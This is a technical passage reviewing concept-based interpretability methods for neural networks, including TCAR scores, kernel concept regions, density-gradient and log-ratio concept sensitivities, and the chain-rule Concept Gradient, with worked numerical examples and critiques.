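Unequal weights can give a more powerful test than equal ones. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) learn the witness function on one part of the data and test it on the rest. The best version accounts for the variability of the data as well as the means. The support vector classifier similarly replaces the equal weights of the Parzen classifier with learned ones.

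The same mathematics shows how contamination in the concept set changes ρ. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) considers a background sample in which a fraction ε of points comes from another distribution. The witness function shrinks in proportion to ε, and MMD² in proportion to ε². Suppose that a fraction ε of the negatives are in fact striped, as can happen when analysts use random photographs, and that these have the same distribution as the positives. They cancel a fraction ε of the positives' density, so ρ becomes (1 − ε)ρ. Because ρ shrinks but keeps its sign, the Parzen region stays the same apart from sampling noise.

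### The TCAR score

Crabbé and van der Schaar consider a concept important for an input if the input's representation lies in the concept's region. For a class k with a set of examples D_k, the TCAR score is

TCAR = (number of x in D_k with g(x) in the region) / (number of x in D_k).

A score of 0.9 for zebras and stripes means that 90% of the zebra images fall in the "striped" region. In the four-point example, the score is 1 for a class made up of the two striped corners and 0 for a class made up of the plain ones. The TCAV score for the striped class was 0.5.

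TCAR, like a probe's accuracy, is computed without the output map l. The striped class would still score 1 if the output were −h₁h₂, which falls where stripes are present. The score also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a concept that supports a class from one that counts against it. Crabbé and van der Schaar mention the gradient of ρ as a local substitute for the concept vector, which would make the measure depend on l, but TCAR does not use it.

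They also define a score for two concepts with regions R₁ and R₂. It is the Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap between sets:

TCAR(1, 2) = (number of x with g(x) in both R₁ and R₂) / (number of x with g(x) in R₁ or R₂ or both).

The score is 1 if the same inputs fall in both regions and 0 if no input falls in both. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the regions for "loop" and "curvature" overlapped substantially. The labels alone would produce such an overlap. Crabbé and van der Schaar label five digits as having a loop, and label those five and the digits 3 and 5 as curved, so two perfect classifiers would score 5/7 if the digits were equally common. A high overlap can therefore reflect which concepts occur together in the data rather than how the network relates them.

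Because ρ is graded, it can also help analysts name features that a network has learned without labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a self-explaining neural network to recognise digits. This type of network learns its own concepts and weights them for each prediction. They then correlated the weight of each learned concept with the densities of the named concepts. One learned concept correlated with vertical lines (r = .71), another with horizontal lines (.71) and a third with loops (.57). The other two had no clear match.

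### Rotations, shifts and changes of scale

The coordinates of a representation are partly arbitrary. Rotating the space after g and undoing the rotation before l would not change the function the network computes. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that such a rotation does not affect their results if the kernel is radial, as the Gaussian kernel is. A radial kernel depends only on distance, so it can be written as κ(h, h′) = χ(‖h − h′‖) for some function χ.

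Let τ be an invertible map that preserves distances, and replace g by τ∘g and l by l∘τ⁻¹. Every kernel value stays the same, because

χ(‖τ(h) − τ(h′)‖) = χ(‖h − h′‖).

The density is a sum of kernel values, so it is unchanged too. The support vector classifier depends on the representations only through kernel values, so its weights, its constant β and its labels also stay the same. The TCAR score counts these labels and therefore does not change.

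Rotations, reflections, shifts and their combinations are the only maps that preserve distances in ordinary space. Other changes of coordinates can alter the region. Multiplying every coordinate by s has the same effect as replacing γ with sγ. Stretching a single coordinate changes which examples are neighbours, and can do so without changing the network's output. For example, doubling a rectified linear unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. The rescaled network computes the same function as the original but can have different concept regions.

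The mean difference is less fragile in this respect. If an invertible matrix A transforms the representations, the mean difference v becomes Av and the gradient becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀ∇l. Their dot product is still ∇l·v, so a TCAV score based on the mean difference stays the same under rotation, scaling and stretching.

The proof also assumes a fixed γ, but scikit-learn by default sets γ² = 1/(d·V), where d is the number of coordinates and V is the variance of all the coordinate values pooled together. This rule compensates for uniform scaling, but it makes the bandwidth depend on where the origin is, so invariance to shifts is only approximate with default settings. For the four points, V = 1. Shifting them all by (10, 0) raises V to 26 and makes the bandwidth about five times as wide, although no distance between points has changed.

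### Which pixels signal the concept

Feature attribution methods give each pixel a score for its contribution to a network's output. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply them to the function ρ∘g instead of the class probability, which produces a map of the pixels that make an image look striped to the network. In their experiments they use Integrated Gradients, which compares the image x with an uninformative baseline x̄ and adds up the gradient along the straight line between them:

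aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂(ρ∘g)/∂xᵢ (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

The scores add up to ρ(g(x)) − ρ(g(x̄)), so each pixel's score is its share of the difference in density. Pixels with positive scores bring the image closer to the concept, and those with negative scores move it away. The baseline was a black image for digits, a flat line for heartbeats and a heavily blurred copy of the photograph for birds.

The support vector classifier's labels can't be used here because a label of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. Crabbé and van der Schaar first tried computing ρ from only the support vectors, but the scores often vanished, probably because a Gaussian kernel falls off quickly with distance and many images had no support vector nearby. So they returned to the full density, with at most 250 examples per set, and tuned γ so that the sign of ρ separated the positives from the negatives. The pixel maps and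 the TCAR scores therefore come from different functions, which may disagree about an image.

They evaluated the maps by correlating them with each other and with ordinary attribution maps for the predicted class. On digits, heartbeats and birds, the correlation with ordinary attribution was below .25 in absolute value. The maps for most pairs of concepts were also weakly correlated. The exceptions were plausible. The maps for loops and curvature on digits had a correlation of .71, and those for striped and solid backs on birds had a correlation of −.86.

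These results show that the maps are specific to a concept, but not that they highlight the right pixels. Some of the maps for breast colour included pixels outside the bird's breast. The maps also leave out l, so they cannot show whether the highlighted pixels affect the predicted class.

### Choosing the kernel and the examples

Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend fitting classifiers with several kernels and comparing them on held-out examples. On digits, the Matérn kernel, another radial kernel, classified every training example correctly, but the Gaussian kernel did better on held-out examples.

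Accuracy on the digit concepts stopped improving at about 200 examples per set. Analysts therefore need several times the 30 examples that Kim and colleagues sometimes used for a direction, although the right number presumably varies with the concept and the layer. For the bird concepts, tuning the kernel, its bandwidth and the error penalty did not improve the classifiers over the default settings.

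To check that a region is more than an artefact, they use a label-shuffling test like that of Pfau and colleagues, but apply it to the classifier's accuracy. They use 100 shuffles for digits and heartbeats but only 25 for birds, where each fit takes a lot of computation. With 25 shuffles, the usual p-value cannot fall below 1/26, or about .04, so even the strongest result only just passes the .05 threshold. The test checks whether a layer encodes the concept and, unlike TCAV's significance test, does not involve the class score.

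### Tests of robustness

In one robustness test, Crabbé and van der Schaar used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to alter a network's prediction as much as possible. They changed each pixel of the digit images by at most 0.1, then measured the correlation between the TCAR scores and the true proportion of each class that has the concept. The correlation was .99 with no perturbed images, .97 when half of the test images were perturbed and .90 when all of them were.

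The region is therefore fairly reliable at detecting the concept under this attack. But the attack targeted the network's output, which TCAR does not use. A harder test would perturb the images to change ρ∘g directly, which is possible because the function is differentiable. The result can also be read less favourably, because an explanation that hardly changes when the network's predictions do has missed whatever caused the change.

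Another test used birds cut out of their photographs and placed on random backgrounds. The correlation between TCAR scores and true proportions was .82, compared with .86 for the original photographs. The concept classifiers thus relied little on the backgrounds, even though their training examples had natural ones.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, built networks whose predictions stay the same under certain symmetries. For example, shifting a recorded heartbeat in time, with the end wrapping round to the beginning, leaves the prediction unchanged. Such a shift neither adds nor removes a concept, so a concept classifier should give the same answer before and after. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured the share of concept labels that stayed the same, averaged over the symmetries.

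Whether a shifted heartbeat kept its label depended on the layer. In an invariant layer, the shifted heartbeat has the same representation as the original, so any classifier, whether a linear probe or a kernel classifier, gives both the same label. In an equivariant layer, usually an earlier one, the representation shifts along with the input. The label can then change with either kind of classifier, and in the experiments it sometimes did.

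This is compatible with the proof for radial kernels, which applies only when the concept examples and the input are transformed in the same way. Shifting the heartbeat reorders the coordinates of an equivariant layer, which preserves distances if the examples are shifted too. The 2023 study shifts only the input, so its distances to the examples can change.

Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend using an invariant layer where possible. Otherwise, an analyst can apply the classifier to many transformed copies of the input and average the answers to get the share of copies in which the classifier detects the concept. For a heartbeat with 187 time steps, full invariance takes 187 copies. On heartbeats and on images of clothes, the kernel classifiers needed fewer copies than the linear probes to become consistent. For the density with a radial kernel, an analyst could get the same average by adding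 every shifted copy of each example to the concept set, because shifting the input one way changes its distance to an example exactly as much as shifting the example the other way.

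## The density gradient as a local concept vector

The TCAR score leaves out the output map l, so it cannot show whether an output depends on the concept. Differentiating l requires a direction, and a region with a curved boundary has no single normal. In their main text, Crabbé and van der Schaar write that there is no obvious way to adapt concept vectors to such boundaries, but they suggest one in an appendix. At each representation h, they take the direction in which the concept density ρ rises fastest, and they define the sensitivity as

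S(x) = ∇ρ(h) · ∇l(h), where h = g(x).

This has the same form as the conceptual sensitivity in TCAV, with ∇ρ(h) in place of the fixed vector v. ∇ρ(h) can differ from one input to the next, which makes it a local concept vector. S is positive when a small step along ∇ρ(h) raises the output.

### Pulls and pushes from the examples

For the Gaussian kernel, the gradient of a single term is

∇κ(h, hₙ) = 2γ² κ(h, hₙ)(hₙ − h).

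The vector hₙ − h is the displacement from h to the example. Adding these terms for the positives and subtracting them for the negatives gives

∇ρ(h) = (2γ²/N) [Σₙ κ(h, hₙ⁺)(hₙ⁺ − h) − Σₙ κ(h, hₙ⁻)(hₙ⁻ − h)].

Each positive example pulls h towards itself, and each negative example pushes h away. The strength of the pull or push from an example at distance r from h is proportional to r·exp(−γ²r²). It is zero at the example itself, greatest at r = 1/(γ√2), and close to zero far away.

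The same sum appears in mean shift, a clustering algorithm that Fukunaga and Hostetler introduced in 1975. The algorithm moves a point to the kernel-weighted mean of the data around it and repeats this until the point reaches a local peak of the density. As *Data-driven density derivative estimation, with applications to nonparametric clustering and bump hunting* (2012) explains, each move follows the density gradient divided by the density. To see the connection, write ρ₊ and ρ₋ for the average closeness to the positives and to the negatives, so that ρ = ρ₊ − ρ₋. Let m₊(h) and m₋(h) be the means of the positives and negatives, weighted by their closeness to h. Then

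∇ρ(h) = 2γ² [ρ₊(h)(m₊(h) − h) − ρ₋(h)(m₋(h) − h)].

The density gradient is a mean shift towards the positives minus a mean shift towards the negatives, each multiplied by the local density of its set. Other kernels whose gradient is also a displacement times a weight give similar sums. *Weighted quantization using MMD* (2025) lists the inverse multiquadric and the differentiable Matérn kernels among these.

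### Linear, wide and narrow kernels

With the linear kernel, the density is h·(p̄ − n̄), so its gradient is the mean difference p̄ − n̄ at every h, and the local concept vector is a single global vector.

A very wide Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same direction. As γ approaches zero, every kernel value approaches 1, and

∇ρ(h) ≈ 2γ² [(p̄ − h) − (n̄ − h)] = 2γ²(p̄ − n̄).

For the four points, with positives at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negatives at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the term in p̄ − n̄ is zero. The next term gives ρ(h) ≈ 8γ⁴h₁h₂, a multiple of the output l(h) = h₁h₂. A wide kernel would therefore give an excellent concept vector here, but only because the two means coincide exactly. With 50 random positives and 50 random negatives, each coordinate of p̄ − n̄ has a standard deviation of 0.2. At the corners, this noise is larger than the useful term when γ is below about 0.22.

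With a very narrow kernel, the nearest example alone determines the direction of the density gradient. If that example lies at squared distance D² and the next at D² + Δ, the second example's kernel value is exp(−γ²Δ) times the first's, a ratio that approaches zero as γ grows and the kernel narrows. The gradient then points towards the nearest example if that is a positive example and away from it if it is a negative one.

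Rotating the representation space does not change S if the density is estimated with a radial kernel. When a rotation matrix R takes each h to Rh, the density at each point stays the same, and the gradients ∇ρ and ∇l become R∇ρ and R∇l. Their dot product is ∇ρᵀRᵀR∇l = ∇ρ·∇l, because RᵀR is the identity matrix.

### Computing a score for a class

Crabbé and van der Schaar give no algorithm for S, but the definition implies these steps:

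1. Compute the representations of the 2N concept examples once and store them.
2. Choose the bandwidth.
3. For each input in the class, compute h, then compute ∇l(h) with one backward pass through the later layers.
4. Compute the 2N kernel values, add up the weighted displacements to get ∇ρ(h), and take the dot product with ∇l(h).

With 250 examples per set and a layer of 2,048 coordinates, computing the distances and the weighted sum each takes about a million multiplications per input. A fixed concept vector needs only 2,048. The extra work is small compared with a pass through a large image network, which takes billions of multiplications. Storage and computation grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, which can reach hundreds of thousands in early convolutional layers.

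The analyst then has to combine the values of S across the class. TCAV computes the share of inputs with S > 0, which uses only the sign of S. Schnoor and colleagues interpret a share near 1 as mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral, and near 0 as mostly negative. Averaging S instead keeps the magnitudes, which Graziani and colleagues considered missing from TCAV. But the magnitude of S depends partly on how far h is from the concept examples, which has nothing to do with the output.

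Dividing S by the length of ∇ρ removes that dependence and gives an ordinary directional derivative. Applying the chain rule means dividing by the squared length instead, as in *Concept Gradient* (2022). An analyst could also take a step of fixed length along ∇ρ and record the change in the output, as Pfau and colleagues do along a fixed vector in Robust CAV. They subtract 0.5 when they pool these changes over a dataset, so that a score of zero means the concept is irrelevant.

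### A sign reversal beyond the centre

Evaluated at the four points themselves, the density gradient detects the concept's influence at both striped corners, unlike a single direction. With γ = 1, S is 0.07 at both corners, so the share of positive signs is 1, whereas the TCAV score was 0.5. If the output were −h₁h₂, S would be −0.07 at both corners and the share would be 0. The TCAR score would still be 1, because it does not depend on the output.

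The value of 0.07 is suspiciously small, though, and nearby points show why. For a point (t, t) on the diagonal through the striped corners,

S = 8t · exp(−2 − 2t²) · sinh 2t · (cosh 2t − t sinh 2t).

| Point | Output l | Density ρ | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0.30 | −0.90 |

The output keeps rising along the diagonal, but S falls almost to zero at the corner and is strongly negative beyond it. At (1, 1), the point coincides with the positive example, which therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. The remaining gradient, ∇ρ = (0.036, 0.036), comes almost entirely from a weak push by the two negatives. At (1.5, 1.5), the same positive pulls the point back, contributing about −0.30 in each coordinate, while all the other examples together contribute less than 0.01. S changes sign at t ≈ 1.03,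 where the density peaks.

The density measures how closely a representation resembles the positive examples, and a closer resemblance does not always mean more of the concept. An animal with unusually bold stripes may lie beyond the centre of the striped cluster. Moving it towards the centre makes it more typical and, in this example, also lowers the output. S = −0.90 therefore correctly measures how the output changes as the input becomes more like the positive examples, but it does not show that stripes lower the output.

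In most clusters, about half of the points lie beyond the centre. If the representations of a class fall on the diagonal, with t normally distributed around 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, S is positive for only about 54% of them. An analyst who counts signs would conclude, as they would with TCAV, that the concept has almost no influence.

Averaging doesn't help either. The mean of S over the three points in the table is −0.15.

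The density gradient can reverse sign even without nonlinearity. For example, with one positive example at 1 and one negative example at −1 on a line, and the output l(h) = h, the mean difference gives a positive sensitivity everywhere, but the density gradient with γ = 1 reverses sign at h ≈ 1.03. So when a concept is a linear direction, the local vector can be worse than the global vector it generalises.

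A wider kernel moves the reversal to a larger t. On the diagonal of the four-point example, the sign changes where t·tanh(2γ²t) = 1, which gives t ≈ 1.03 for γ = 1, 1.54 for γ = 0.5 and 2.89 for γ = 0.25. Classification accuracy can't be used to choose among these values of γ, because the sign of ρ is correct at every point for any bandwidth.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, described the same problem for support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, using an example with two clusters on a line, one for each class. Outside the clusters, the decision function returns towards zero, so its derivative points in the wrong direction.

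### Taking logarithms

The remedy that Baehrens and colleagues propose is to differentiate an estimated class probability. For equally large concept sets, the estimate is

P(h) = ρ₊(h) / (ρ₊(h) + ρ₋(h)).

Far beyond the positives, ρ₊ and ρ₋ both approach zero, but ρ₋ falls much faster, so P keeps rising towards 1. Using ∇P in place of ∇ρ at the three points in the table gives sensitivities of 0.32, 0.14 and 0.03. These all have the right sign, but they shrink as P approaches 1.

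A logarithm removes the fading. The log ratio log ρ₊ − log ρ₋ is positive exactly where ρ is positive, so it defines the same Parzen region. Its gradient is

∇(log ρ₊ − log ρ₋) = 2γ² [m₊(h) − m₋(h)],

the difference between the two local means. It points in the same direction as ∇P, because ∇P = P(1 − P) ∇(log ρ₊ − log ρ₋), and the factor P(1 − P) is what shrinks when P is near 0 or 1. Compared with ∇ρ, it gives the two mean shifts equal weight, so the terms containing −h cancel and nothing pulls the point back to the centre of its own cluster.

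In the four-point example with γ = 1, this version of S is 4t·tanh(4t) on the diagonal, which gives 1.9, 4.0 and 6.0 at the three points. It rises because the slope of the output rises, while the gradient of the log ratio stays close to (2, 2). Off the diagonal it is

S = 2(h₁ + h₂) tanh(2(h₁ + h₂)) + 2(h₁ − h₂) tanh(2(h₁ − h₂)),

which is positive everywhere except at the origin, where the output has no slope. No published work appears to have put the log ratio into a concept sensitivity. The step is a short extrapolation from existing methods, but nobody seems to have tested it for this purpose.

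Another advantage of the log ratio is that its gradient includes the usual linear vectors as special cases. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) study vectors that people add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. They show that if the desired and undesired activations follow two Gaussian distributions with identity covariance, the gradient of the log ratio is the difference between their means at every point. If a logistic probe estimates the ratio, the gradient is the probe's normal vector.

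Kernel smoothing preserves the Gaussian result. For two round clouds with variance σ² in each coordinate and unlimited data, the smoothed log ratio has the gradient

(μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ² + 1/(2γ²)),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the centres of the positive and negative clouds. The direction is the mean difference for any bandwidth, so the log ratio avoids the failure of ∇ρ on a linear concept.

Dalili and colleagues also derive the kernel version as a limiting case of their own method, on a sphere instead of in flat space. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) uses a related vector to train a generator, moving its samples along a mean shift towards real data minus a mean shift towards generated data. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) writes this field as a difference of two kernel-weighted local means, which is the log-ratio gradient up to a constant factor. The field is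 zero when the real and generated data have the same distribution, so for concept sets the vector is zero when the positives and negatives are indistinguishable.

The gradient can still be zero at some points when the two sets differ. Baehrens and colleagues give an example with three clusters in a row, where the middle one belongs to a different class from the outer two. The class probability and the log ratio both reach their maximum at the centre of the middle cluster, so both gradients are zero there. They suggest using the matrix of second derivatives, whose leading eigenvector gives the axis along which the probability changes most. It doesn't give a direction along that axis, because both directions lead out of the class.

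### Where examples are sparse

Far from all examples, ∇ρ is close to zero. In the four-point example it gives S = −0.004 at (3, 3), which has the wrong sign, but its small size at least indicates that there is little data nearby. Baehrens and colleagues make a similar point about Gaussian process classifiers, whose gradients can point the wrong way at the edge of the data but are too short there to matter much. The small size doesn't help if the analyst counts signs, because a tiny negative value then counts as much as a large positive one. Nor does size reveal the error just beyond a cluster's centre, where the reversed vector is still long.

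The gradient of the log ratio does not show when a point is far from the data. It approaches 2γ² times the vector from the nearest negative example to the nearest positive one, however distant both are. At (10, 10), the sensitivity is 40, although ρ₊ is about 2 × 10⁻⁷¹. Both densities would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so software has to compute the ratio from logarithms throughout.

One wrong label can also reverse the sign of the sensitivity. Suppose there are 100 positives at the striped corners, 99 negatives at the plain corners, and one striped animal at (2, 2) labelled "plain". At (3, 3), the mislabelled example accounts for almost all of ρ₋, so m₋ ≈ (2, 2), while m₊ ≈ (1, 1). The log-ratio sensitivity changes from 12 to −12. The density-gradient sensitivity also changes sign, but only from −0.004 to 0.012.

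An analyst who uses the log ratio should therefore check how much data supports each value. The steering method of Dalili and colleagues does this by combining a prompt's closeness to the desired and undesired examples into a support score, then comparing that score with those of familiar prompts. Prompts with ordinary support get the full intervention. Above a chosen percentile of unfamiliarity, the strength falls linearly, reaching zero for a prompt with less support than any familiar prompt.

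They calibrated this gate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, and tested it on four other benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt from another benchmark had lower support than a TruthfulQA prompt in 93% of pairs on average. Differences in prompt format explain part of the separation.

Loosening the gate by raising its cut-off from the 60th to the 90th percentile reduced the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 49.7% to 43.6%. Without steering, accuracy was 48.7%. The experiment used the full method, not the plain log ratio, but it illustrates the danger of applying a local vector where the examples give little information about the right direction.

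The simplest equivalent for a concept sensitivity would be to exclude poorly supported inputs from the class score and report how many were excluded. Dalili and colleagues also describe a simpler gate, based on the distance to the 32nd-nearest undesired example, which an analyst could adapt here.

### Many dimensions

Vanishing gradients are a problem in practice as well as in theory. Crabbé and van der Schaar first computed pixel scores from support vectors alone, and these scores often vanished. S would vanish too, because it uses the same ∇ρ. Even after returning to the full concept sets, they used 1,000 trials to tune the kernel width.

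A rough calculation shows why the width is hard to choose. If a layer has d independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with variance V, the squared distance between two representations is about 2dV. With scikit-learn's default of γ² = 1/(dV), a typical kernel value is e⁻² ≈ 0.14, which is large enough to work with.

In high dimensions, all the examples are almost equally far from a typical h. The logarithm of the kernel value varies between examples with a standard deviation of √(6/d). For d = 2,048 this is 0.054, so the weights differ by only about 5%. If the two sets also have similar covariances, ∇ρ is close to a multiple of the difference between their means, so the direction of the local vector barely depends on h.

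Narrowing the kernel brings back the vanishing gradients. Giving the logarithm a standard deviation of 1 would require raising γ² about 18-fold, which would make a typical kernel value about 10⁻¹⁶. The log ratio avoids this shrinkage because it divides by the density, but it doesn't make the direction more reliable.

Real representations have correlated coordinates and distinct clusters, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. There may therefore be a useful range of widths between these extremes. A simple check is to compute ∇ρ at many inputs and compare the directions. If they are nearly parallel, the analyst can use a single vector instead.

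The number of examples the method needs depends on whether it is meant to estimate the gradient of the original density or of a smoothed one. At a fixed bandwidth, ∇ρ is a difference of two averages of bounded terms, so the standard error of each coordinate falls as 1/√N in any number of dimensions. However, it converges to the gradient of the smoothed density. *Clustering by Hill-Climbing* (2022) makes this distinction for mean shift, which climbs the smoothed density rather than the original. The two gradients agree only in the limit as the bandwidth shrinks to zero.

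Estimating the gradient of the original density is much harder. For a smooth density and a bandwidth b, the standard analysis gives a bias proportional to b² and a variance proportional to 1/(N·b^(d+2)). The best choice of b balances the squared bias against the variance, and the mean squared error then falls as

N^(−4/(d+6)).

With N examples in d dimensions, the error of a density estimate shrinks as N^(−4/(d+4)). The error of the gradient shrinks more slowly, as N^(−4/(d+6)), so halving it takes 2^((d+6)/4) times as many examples. That is four times as many in two dimensions, 16 times in ten and about 95 million times in a hundred. With 250 examples in a layer of 2,048 coordinates, an analyst can hope to estimate only the blurred version.

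The log ratio has the same problem. Dalili and colleagues leave open whether their kernel field converges to the true log-ratio gradient as the number of samples grows and the bandwidth shrinks.

The best width for estimating the gradient also differs from the best width for estimating the density. *Data-driven density derivative estimation, with applications to nonparametric clustering and bump hunting* recommends choosing the width for mean shift with methods designed for the density gradient. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead tune the width so that the sign of ρ separates the positives from the negatives. That suits a classifier, but many widths can classify equally well and still give S opposite signs.

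### Tests so far

Crabbé and van der Schaar define the density-gradient sensitivity S but do not test it. Their experiments cover the accuracy of the regions, the TCAR scores and the pixel maps. They write that S allows every interpretation of concept vectors to be used for regions too, but the sign reversal contradicts this. No later test of S appears to have been published.

The closest evidence comes from Baehrens and colleagues, though they explained classifiers in terms of input features, not neural networks in terms of concepts. In one experiment on 150 iris flowers, a classifier separated the species versicolor from a combined class of setosa and virginica. Like the striped animals, the combined class has two clusters. They used the gradient of the kernel-based class probability as the local explanation vector for each flower. For setosa, the vectors pointed toward versicolor's larger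 petals, and for virginica, toward its smaller ones. These directions are opposite, so a single direction could not represent both.

They also explained the classifications of a support vector machine that distinguished handwritten twos from eights. The kernel estimate's classifications differed from the machine's on only 2% of the test digits. For many twos, the vectors showed which strokes to add to make an eight. For some eights, steps along the vector never produced a two, which they attributed to these digits lying deep inside the cloud of eights.

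A larger experiment shows the value and the risk of averaging local gradients. Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier to predict which of 6,512 compounds cause mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. They ranked the substructures by their average gradient over the test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations had an average rank of 19. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, which appeared in very few compounds in the data, ranked 81st. The five substructures known to counteract the harmful ones had an average rank of 138.

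The ranking hid an exception for steroids. Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, had gradients just below zero in almost all steroids that contained them, but positive gradients in almost all other compounds that did. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides. The exception was visible in the gradients for individual compounds but would have been lost in an average over all of them.

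None of these experiments measures how a network's output depends on a concept inside one of its layers. The networks that Pfau and colleagues trained to use contrast as a cue for cancer would allow a direct test. An analyst could compute S once with the density gradient and once with the log ratio, then compare each value with how much the prediction changes when the image's contrast is changed.

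## The view that a concept is a function: the chain-rule Concept Gradient

The sensitivities above measure how the output changes as the representation moves in some direction. *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how the output changes per unit of the concept. It treats the concept as a differentiable function c(h), which can be an explicit formula, such as the perimeter of a cell, or a classifier trained on examples. Its score, the Concept Gradient (CG), estimates the derivative of the output l with respect to c. An earlier version of the paper, *Concept Gradient*, includes a layer criterion and an experiment that the later version omits.

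### From the chain rule to a score

Suppose first that h is a single number. A small change dh changes the output by l′(h)dh and the concept by c′(h)dh. Dividing one by the other gives

dl/dc = l′(h) / c′(h),

provided that c′(h) is not zero. If the output rises by 6 per unit of h and the concept rises by 2, the output rises by 3 per unit of the concept.

The same argument works with as many concepts as coordinates, if the matrix of concept gradients has an inverse. The concept values then determine h locally, and the derivative is (∇c)⁻¹∇l. Usually, though, there is one concept and a representation with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so ∇c is a vector and has no inverse. Bai and colleagues use the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse ∇c†, a substitute that exists for every matrix. For a non-zero vector, it is the transposed vector divided by its squared length, which gives

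CG(h) = ∇c(h)† ∇l(h) = ∇c·∇l / ‖∇c‖².

The score for a class is the share of its inputs with a positive CG, as in TCAV. An analyst can also average the CG values.

### The smallest change that raises the concept

Many different changes to h raise the concept by the same amount, and they can have different effects on the output. Let s be any smooth function that turns a concept value t back into a representation, so that c(s(t)) = t near the current value. Differentiating both sides gives ∇c·s′ = 1. Every solution has the form

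s′ = ∇c/‖∇c‖² + u, with ∇c·u = 0.

The first term raises the concept at the required rate, and u is any movement that leaves the concept unchanged to first order. This is the one-concept case of a theorem that Bai and colleagues prove for any number of concepts. Along s, the output changes at the rate

∇l·s′ = CG + ∇l·u.

The Concept Gradient sets u to zero. Because the two parts of s′ are perpendicular, ‖s′‖² = 1/‖∇c‖² + ‖u‖², so this choice gives the shortest possible step in Euclidean distance.

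The choice makes no difference if the output depends on h only through the concept. In that case l = p(c(h)) for some function p, so ∇l = p′(c)∇c. This gradient is perpendicular to u, and CG equals p′(c) exactly. Otherwise the score depends on which change in h the analyst chooses. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with two coordinates, h₁ for colour and h₂ for shape, where c = h₁ and l = h₁ − h₂. For any α, a step (1, α) raises the colour by one unit and changes the output by 1 − α. Because a change of colour should not alter the shape, they set α = 0, which gives a score of 1.

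This reasoning relies on colour and shape having perpendicular axes. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, adding stripes shifts the representation by (1, 0), but the linear function that separates striped from plain photographs most cleanly is c(h) = h₁ − ½h₂. Stripes don't affect the output l = h₂, so the correct score is zero. However, the shortest step that raises c by one unit is (0.8, −0.4), which gives CG = −0.4. The real shift (1, 0) also raises c by one unit. It equals the shortest step plus u = (0.2, 0.4), and including u adds 0.4 to the score, which brings it to zero.

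Bai and colleagues write that using the smallest change avoids overestimating a concept's importance. The example shows that it can still overestimate it, because the shortest step in h is not always the step with the smallest effect on the output.

### Linear concepts and scale

If the concept function is linear, c(h) = v·h + b, its gradient is v everywhere and

CG = ∇l·v / ‖v‖² = S / ‖v‖,

where S is the conceptual sensitivity computed with v scaled to length one. The two always have the same sign, so the share of positive values is exactly the TCAV score. Only the scale differs.

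The scale matters when an analyst compares concepts. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are also the concepts. A first layer computes h = (0.01x₁, x₂), and the rest of the network computes l = 10h₁ + h₂. The output is therefore 0.1x₁ + x₂, so the second concept has ten times the effect of the first. In terms of h, the concepts are c₁ = 100h₁ and c₂ = h₂.

| Concept | Gradient ∇c | ∇l·∇c/‖∇c‖ | CG |
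|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | (100, 0) | 10 | 0.1 |
| c₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the squared length of ∇c recovers the true derivatives, while dividing by the length, as TCAV does, ranks the concepts in the wrong order. Bai and colleagues think such extreme differences in scale are uncommon in trained networks, and the choice of normalisation made little difference in their tests on birds.

They also describe the inner product of gradients as a measure of correlation, and say the chain rule allows a causal interpretation. However, for any concept function, the last two columns of the table differ only by the positive factor 1/‖∇c‖, so they always have the same sign. If the sign of one reflects only correlation, so does the sign of the other.

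The correct result in this example also depends on each concept using a single coordinate. Let c = h₁ + h₂ and l = h₁ − ½h₂, which gives CG = 0.5/2 = 0.25. Now measure the second coordinate in units twice as large, so that h₂ = 2k. The same functions become c = h₁ + 2k and l = h₁ − k, and

CG = (1 − 2)/5 = −0.2.

The network computes exactly the same output, but the concept's apparent influence has changed sign. The shortest step is different in the new units.

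Rotations do not affect CG, but stretching a coordinate can, because ∇c and ∇l are both gradients and change in the same way, so the effects do not cancel. They do cancel in a TCAV score based on the mean difference, because stretching has opposite effects on the mean difference and ∇l. Bai and colleagues concede that CG depends on the representation and leave an invariant version to future work.

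### Building the concept function

When the analyst has only labelled examples, Bai and colleagues build c by copying the network, freezing the layers below the chosen cut, and fine-tuning the upper layers to predict the concept instead of the class. The frozen layers compute the same h, so ∇c and ∇l are taken with respect to the same coordinates.

Fitting a concept function takes more data than fitting a direction, because a flexible function can overfit a small concept set. The paper's bird dataset has about 11,000 images with labels for every attribute used. The method also needs access to the network's gradients, and like TCAV, it describes only small changes.

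The cut should be late enough to discard irrelevant information but early enough to keep the concept. *Concept Gradient* expresses this as a choice of the layer that minimises

H(h | C), subject to I(h; C) = I(x; C).

C is the concept label. H(h | C) measures how much h still varies once the label is known, and the mutual information I measures how much information one variable contains about another. Each layer computes its representation from the previous one, so no layer can add information about the concept. The criterion selects the last layer that has not lost any of this information.

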